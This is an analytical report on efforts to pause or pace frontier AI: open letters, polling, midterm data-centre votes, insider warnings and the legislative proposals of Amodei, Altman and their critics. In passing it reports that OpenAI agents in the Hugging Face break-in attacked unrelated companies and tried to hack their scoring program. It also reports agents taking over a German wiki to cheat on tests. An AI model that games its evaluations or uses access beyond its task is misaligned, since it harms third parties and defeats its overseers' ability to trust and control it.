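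Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That is workable, but a government ordering the pause would still have had to choose the threshold.

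For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it.

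They signed to draw attention to the issue. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others hoped to reach regulators or the public. Alan Winfield told the students, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." The sample is small, and people with doubts may have been more willing to talk about them. Still, legislators would have been badly wrong to treat every signature as support for a six-month pause.

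The number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page lists 31,810. The letter leaked before its release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. Removing unverified names could explain the difference.

No leading company stopped training for six months. Musk, the most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. One of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees thought the letter had slowed companies down a little, but admitted this was impossible to know. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, had used the letter to press its member states to adopt ethical principles for AI, a much milder policy than a pause.

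### What one sentence gained and lost

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach with a short statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Some executives had previously expressed such fears only in private.

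The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three years later, also signed. The companies' support was especially valuable because a warning from the people building the technology is hard to dismiss as ignorant.

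None of them had to change their plans to sign, however, because the sentence doesn't specify who should do what, or by when. All three witnesses at the July 2023 Senate hearing had signed it, yet each gave Congress a different first priority. A signatory could also believe that the safest course was to build powerful AI before somebody less careful did.

This was a reasonable trade in 2023, when many politicians had never heard a serious person mention extinction. The center wanted to make the subject easier to discuss, and members of the House of Lords were still quoting the sentence in 2026.

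### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute then released its short *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

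The list is much broader politically than either list from 2023. Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump in his first term, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also names evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mark Beall, who has testified to Congress about superintelligence. Republican and Democratic politicians could each find a signatory their voters trust. However, the call for a prohibition lost the companies' support, since many of them openly aim to build superintelligence and their chief executives could hardly sign.

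Even this text is open to different interpretations. On its release, Stuart Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second goes further, because a superintelligence that scientists had shown to be safe would remain illegal until the public wanted it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

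The definition of superintelligence also varies. The press release describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's page describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" of them. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so a legislator drafting a ban would have to choose between them.

The statement kept gaining signatures after its release. One of the institute's pages shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another shows 134,015. Eleven months after the release, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban in Congress that, unlike the one in the statement, would be permanent. The statement may have made their bill easier to propose, but Sanders was also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in and to warnings from inside the companies, so nobody can say how much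 the signatures contributed.

### Whether the 2023 letter distracted from present harms

The March letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who were among the letter's fiercest critics. In DAIR (2023), a reply published by Gebru's research institute, they argued that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing. They cited worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate, and the people most affected to have a say.

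The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive". It said it had supported work on present harms, including the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI.

The letter partly supports this reply. It asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda or automate away fulfilling jobs, and it proposed watermarks and liability. The critics overstated their case in writing that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, but they were right that it didn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. The signatories were also less focused on extinction than the critics assumed. Those who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec worried about misinformation, lost jobs, the environment and concentrated power, which were close to the critics' own concerns.

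Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction reduces concern about other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against the claim that the public has a fixed amount of concern. However, the review points out that institutions might behave differently from individuals. Funding and regulatory attention are limited in a way that concern is not, so a committee with time for one AI hearing may have to choose between loss of control and data theft.

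A second version of the criticism is that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound more impressive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting boom made people worry about extinction. This fits the history better, since the letter came four months after ChatGPT's release.

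### PauseAI's protests and lobbying

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, relies on volunteers who protest in person. They demonstrated outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023 and outside the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, that November. In May 2024, shortly before the next summit in Seoul, they protested in about a dozen countries. Most of these protests drew small crowds.

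PauseAI also asks its volunteers to lobby their own representatives. Volunteers are less likely than professional advisers to be able to answer technical questions, but they can vote for or against the representative they are talking to. Judging by ControlAI's experience in Britain, volunteers who get a meeting should do better than people who send a form email.

PauseAI's clearest success with legislators involved a much smaller request than a pause. In 2025, it accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public promise about safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Volunteers protested outside the company's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians then signed a letter that PauseAI had organised. The campaign shows that protesters can get lawmakers' attention, but it is weak evidence that those lawmakers would support a pause, because a politician can ask a company to keep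 a promise without having any opinion about superintelligence.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom for an all-day meeting it called the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers and guests included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Steve Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders.

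Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were both alarmed by AI and attacked the industry's leaders. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders warned of AI escaping human control and that Bannon called AI the defining issue of our time, though Bannon also told the audience, "We're not doomers."

Their remedies were hard to combine. Sanders promised to introduce his superintelligence ban and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Sanders's treaty would need Chinese cooperation, and Bannon's measures would make it less likely. A senator could satisfy both men by voting for a domestic ban, since Bannon had signed the October statement, but could not satisfy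 both on how to deal with China.

The institute's 33 "pro-human" principles helped bring the two together. They include keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable, which almost anyone worried about AI can accept. Like the one-sentence statement, the principles attract broad support by staying general. The coalition shows legislators that the issue crosses party lines, but its members would not agree on a single bill.

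The Assembly did not persuade Trump or Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House. Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" the day before, and Johnson had said over the weekend that a moratorium would let China get ahead.

### What the polls measure

Campaigners often use polls to show legislators that the public agrees with them. García Martínez showed British parliamentarians ControlAI's YouGov figures, and she sometimes cited American polls by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. YouGov is a reputable pollster, but its clients choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. Polls by news organisations are a useful check because those organisations have no bill to promote.

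The table below draws on Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and two Fox News reports, *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). It uses Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* for Politico's poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) for the poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

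| Sponsor | Date | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 72% would slow AI down, 8% would speed it up |
| ControlAI | By May 2025 | British public | 79% for an AI regulator, 87% for proof of safety before release |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | US public | 64% against superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe |
| Fox News | December 2025 | 1,001 US registered voters | About 80% for careful development, 20% for rapid |
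| Fox News | May 2026 | 1,002 US registered voters | 77% call AI regulation urgent |
| Politico | September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | 45–51% for a pause, 31–40% for continuing |
| CBS News | September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Slow down; very few would stop AI completely |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

ControlAI's figures look believable beside the others. Its 79% support for a British regulator is close to the 77% of American voters who told Fox that regulation was urgent. In the same Fox poll, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ, but large majorities favor regulation even in polls whose sponsors don't campaign for it.

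Support for a pause is much lower than support for proof of safety. In Politico's poll, 51% of people in Britain chose a pause, compared with the 87% in ControlAI's poll who favoured proof of safety. Some people may have become less worried between the two polls, but more likely they like the idea of safety tests and are less sure about halting a technology that might help them. An MP who has seen only the 87% could easily overestimate the demand for a pause.

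Advocates also exaggerate poll results. When the Future of Life Institute found that only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting 5 from 100, which would count everyone who was undecided or wanted only light regulation as an opponent of the race. The institute's 64% figure is a better measure of support for its statement.

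### How the choice of answers changes support for a pause

In September 2026, a Public First poll for Politico asked Americans to choose between two positions on AI development. About half chose the position that AI is already good enough and developers should pause further work to reduce the risks. The alternative was that developers should carry on because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits.

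CBS News and YouGov began interviewing a day after Public First finished, and gave respondents the option of saying they wanted AI to slow down. Many chose it, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to stay competitive and had to develop it faster than China.

Politico's poll offered only pausing or continuing, so people who wanted AI companies to be more careful had to choose the pause. In the CBS poll, they could choose to slow down instead. The half who chose a pause in Politico's poll therefore probably includes many people who would prefer to slow down. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since "stop completely" sounds more final than "pause", and the two polls also used different samples. To measure the effect of the third option, a pollster would have to split one sample at random, offering half the people a choice between pausing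 and continuing and the other half the same choice plus slowing down.

In all six countries Politico polled, more people wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, but reporters overstated the result. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, but the figures it published range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and the British figure exceeds 50% by less than the margin of error.

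Republican legislators would probably look first at Trump's voters. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the poll, says 44% of them supported a pause and 40% supported continuing, a gap that could be due to chance. Nearly half also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. These voters can therefore look cautious or competitive to a senator, depending on which of the two results the senator reads.

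### Why people want AI to slow down

More Americans see a high risk of hacking and job losses from AI than of human extinction. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of hacking, 65% of the loss of many jobs, and 33% of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third is a large share for so extreme an outcome, but a legislator could respond to the more common worries with a cybersecurity law and help for displaced workers, without restricting frontier AI.

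Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In Fox's December poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% the states and 24% Congress. A member of Congress who proposes a federal pause can cite broad support for caution, but not for congressional oversight of AI.

The AI Policy Institute's poll also shows how little a majority can achieve by itself. In July 2023, 72% of American voters wanted AI to slow down, but Congress passed no law to slow it in the next three years. People can sincerely hold an opinion and never vote on it. Polls that ask only whether people would like slower AI don't measure whether the issue affects their vote, and elections are the best test of that.

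### What voters rejected in the midterms

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters in the November 2026 elections were objecting to more than power bills and new data centers. He believes they want a pause on AI development itself. Krueger has a stake in this reading, because he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, and wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

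Communities across the country voted on measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and nearly all passed. Krueger counts 40 defeats for the industry in 41 votes. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports 44 defeats in 47 votes, with two results still to come. By every count, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

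The ballot measures on data centres were local, and none of them proposed a pause on AI. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading, because no state voted on a statewide ban and the industry won in North Dakota. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to prohibit data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while voters in Kansas adopted a local ten-year ban on those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A company that can't build in Trenton can still train the same model at a data centre somewhere else.

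The reasons people gave were mostly local too. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that voters worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters she did not oppose AI in general.

Better evidence comes from a national survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, in which researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. This is a serious problem for Krueger's argument, because respondents were free to say that they wanted AI to stop.

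The exit polls give him more support. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters tend to oppose a data centre in their community. People who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Some of the anger at data centres is therefore probably anger at AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, calls data centres a symbol of voters' fear that AI will replace them at work. That fear could lead voters to support a pause, but it could just as well lead them to demand job protection.

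Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS's exit poll found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre near them but still mainly voted for Republican candidates, even though Trump supports building more.

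Individual races are hard to interpret. Krueger points to Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, who called for a moratorium on data centres and won. But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also announced a halt to new permits and lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called it a pause "in name only". Voters may have punished Abbott for changing his mind too late, or they may have been voting against Republicans that year.

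Krueger's best evidence comes from opinion polls rather than the election. Besides Politico's survey, he cites one in which most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, wanted American AI companies to pause until Congress acts, even if nobody else paused. If differently worded questions produce similar results, that would be direct evidence of demand for a pause. The ballot measures show only that many people dislike AI or its data centers enough to go out and vote accordingly.

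Politicians can still act on the results as if they were a vote for a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wants a pause on advanced AI to be at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Other members may conclude that voters want cheaper electricity. In September, House leaders had already scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from the energy costs of new data centres.

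## Warnings from inside AI companies

A senator has more trouble dismissing warnings as science fiction when they come from the people who build the models, because these people have used the newest models before their release and most campaigners have not. Insiders also seem to have something to lose. An employee who criticises a company may give up a salary and shares, and a chief executive who calls the company's product dangerous gives regulators a reason to restrict it. Even a lawmaker who can't judge the technical claim can see these risks.

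Lawmakers also have reasons to doubt insiders. Most own shares in the companies they are warning about, and many have signed agreements that limit what they can reveal. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies. The Hill reports that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Policymakers therefore hear mostly from people who can risk speaking or whose employers don't object.

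### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories want the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

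This request is for tools rather than a slowdown, and it concerns only AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. A government could grant all of it by funding research on verification (ways to check that companies or countries are keeping to an agreed limit) without any company slowing down.

A copy of the list from 28 July shows 1,134 signatories. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. These counts don't show what share of the companies' staff signed.

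The signatories' names impressed people more than their number. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Some signatories wanted much more than the statement requested. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration in AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

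Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous, even though the statement was cautious and OpenAI had helped to word it. Some may have wanted privacy, and others may have worked for companies that had not endorsed it. But if so many people hesitated to sign this statement by name, policymakers should not expect many employees to call openly for a halt.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

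On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the main post drew more than 125 million views.

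Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He thought many people at OpenAI did not understand how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did understand, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives who chose sensible phrases for the press had told him in private that they were afraid.

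Several colleagues still at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said he was not speaking for Anthropic, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

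These replies are better evidence than Coxon's posts alone because they confirm his main claim about what developers believe, though not his dates. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2030. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate. Both men said current models could not cause extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst these models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure.

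Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what would happen as the pressure to win increased. His posts described no rule violation for legislators to investigate. He instead described the mood inside the company, where he said colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time".

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they receive any shares, and Coxon left after four, about ten weeks before the company went public. Leaving without shares cost him money, though nobody has estimated how much. He pointed out that it also meant he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would amount to a pause and went well beyond anything Anthropic supported.

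### What changed in Congress

Congress reacted within a day. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members had demanded urgent action by the end of the week. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans.

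The Hugging Face break-in had already given Congress a reason to worry. OpenAI's agents had worked together, attacked companies unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program scoring them.

Some of the activity that journalists linked to Coxon began before he resigned. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries the previous week to discuss a special committee on AI, Hindustan Times reported. Lieu's kill switch bill dated from July, and Sanders had been calling for a pause for months. Coxon can't have caused any of these, though he probably made them easier to promote.

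Senators Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to Altman the day after Coxon's posts, but their letters were about the break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier. Congress is usually in recess in August, which may explain some of the delay. Reuters had also reported that weekend that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat on tests. The senators may have been responding to that story, to Coxon or to both.

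Most likely, the break-in determined what the response was about, and Coxon made it come sooner. The work that followed, including Hawley's investigation and his "Rogue AI" hearing, concerned something that agents had done and could have gone ahead without Coxon. He had more influence on the sudden burst of statements and Sanders's private briefing. But the two influences overlap, because Coxon himself cited the break-in and called such incidents "warning shots".

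He didn't persuade everyone. One senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Many AI safety researchers had feared this reaction when they avoided asking for a slowdown. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save their staff from learning the subject.

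Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the kill switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for careful policymaking. The attention from Congress was genuine, but the House had only four working days left before the election, and many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027.

### Amodei's first essay and the replies

Four days after Coxon quit, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said the break-in and faster AI progress had changed his mind, and he did not cite Coxon as a reason. Amodei warned other companies not to treat the break-in as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

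Studying the dangers of the models of 2023, he wrote, was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the work he would now use extra time for:

- **Better operations**, such as fixing weaknesses in monitoring and in the locked environments where companies test agents.
- **Alignment research**, so that models stay safe as they grow more capable.
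- **Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
- **Testing**, because a powerful model may behave well only while somebody is examining it.

The essay's one immediate commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. They would have access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they found, with some limits for confidentiality and security. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Any agreement on the speed of AI development depends on outside checks like these, because companies can't otherwise see whether their rivals have slowed down.

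Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported giving evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The news agency ANI reported that Musk posted "Dario is right". But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

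Politicians who wanted to go further treated the essay as an admission. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that within hours some were using it to call for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council later that month.

Two months later, the promise of access looked weaker. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), praises both companies for letting evaluators in but doubts that they are getting the same access as an employee would. He thinks even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds it expensive and annoying to give outsiders full access.

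### What Amodei now asks of Congress

Amodei's essay of 30 November is much closer to a bill. He would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary of its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
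2. **Outside testing.** A government agency or licensed testers would check each model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders roughly the access that Anthropic had promised.
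4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Capability thresholds.** The government could stop a company from training or deploying models above a certain level if their safety had not improved to match.

The second part would let officials temporarily halt a particular model because of evidence about that model. News reports describe it more broadly as a power to halt AI development temporarily, but under Amodei's proposal an official could not use it to stop the whole industry while Congress deliberated. Amodei also wants a set procedure for each decision so that officials can't act secretly or on a whim.

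The waiting period applies to AI research done by AI systems, which is also the subject of *Pacing the Frontier*. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers could still use the new model for safety work and older models for anything. A company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step made it "significantly more capable", and that the waiting period therefore never began.

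Amodei had asked for less earlier in the year. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised him for wanting transparency rules first and binding ones later, even though he expected powerful AI within a year or two. It noted that California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. By June, Amodei wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In November he extended this to training and internal use, so that the law could apply to a model before its release to customers.

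Altman and Brockman's essay, published the same day, offers legislators much less that they can use. They want a company to show that it can monitor a model properly before it passes the first threshold, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. They also promise to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

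It is still a large change of position. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might take "something like a global surveillance regime". Three years later, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made people lose control of the future. But enforcing a limit on how intelligent AI may become also requires stopping anyone who tries to exceed it. If a complete stop needed worldwide surveillance in 2023, a limit probably needs it too, and Altman and Brockman do not explain why a limit would be easier to enforce.

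### What independent advocates want instead

Several groups that fear losing control of AI thought Amodei's proposals fell short. The main differences are over which work would stop and what would allow it to resume.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Models that the government judges too dangerous, and the use of each new model to improve its successors | Better safeguards for a blocked model, 60–90 days for a new one |
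| Altman and Brockman | Progress past a capability threshold | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |
| Lifland | AI research and development | An international slowdown deal, or clear failure to get one |
| Statement of October 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Nothing |

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is the most detailed reply. Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, even though its decisions will be hard to justify with the present science. But he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate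 a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the United States might be able to take that time while staying ahead of China. Lifland thinks it will take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on his view no domestic law can be enough.

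Lifland also estimated that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Lifland estimated that if the company continued it, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

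These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who already favoured a longer halt. Lifland was also generous to Amodei in assuming that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A law limited to significantly better models would gain less time.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to separate his reasons for opposing a pause. Amodei gives three: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country stopped. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, and why he is confident that Anthropic would notice if safe development turned out to be impossible. Amodei promises that the company would stop in that case, but such a promise is worth little unless people know what evidence would trigger it.

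Casar wrote in reply, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The word "pacing" makes these arguments harder to follow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has settled what it means in practice, so opponents misstate what supporters want, and supporters promise benefits that may never appear. A senator who is "for pacing" could support Amodei's 90 days or something close to Lifland's halt.

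### Hype and self-interest

Many people suspect that these warnings serve the companies that make them. The suspicion may be that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and get investors to pay more, or that the leading companies want rules that would burden their smaller rivals. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The argument that these warnings are hype relies heavily on timing. Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in June 2026, the same week it confidentially filed to go public. Quartz (2026) adds that the company had raised $65 billion a few days earlier and had previously weakened its own pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reports that observers linked the call to the company's valuation.

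Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a blogger who uses Anthropic's products every day, extends the pattern. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's September essay. It listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei published the second essay eleven days later. The share price rose that day, by 8.37% at one point, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). But a major index added the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed.

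The blogger admits that the timing proves nothing about intentions. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that an essay published in almost any month would have appeared close to a release or a funding round.

Hype is also a poor explanation for what the employees said. Coxon gave up his chance of shares, and Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be unlikely to reassure investors. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts suggesting a political motive instead. They questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits, some with ties to Anthropic staff, that warn about AI and support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. The Wall Street Journal cited no proof of coordination in its account, and such proof would not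 change the meaning of Hubinger's and Marks's statements.

Outside evidence supports at least one of Amodei's factual claims. METR, the testing nonprofit, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, but found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published report, so policymakers have to trust METR's account of it.

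The companies' best answer to the charge of hype is that they have delayed their own models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of the company's lead of several months. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

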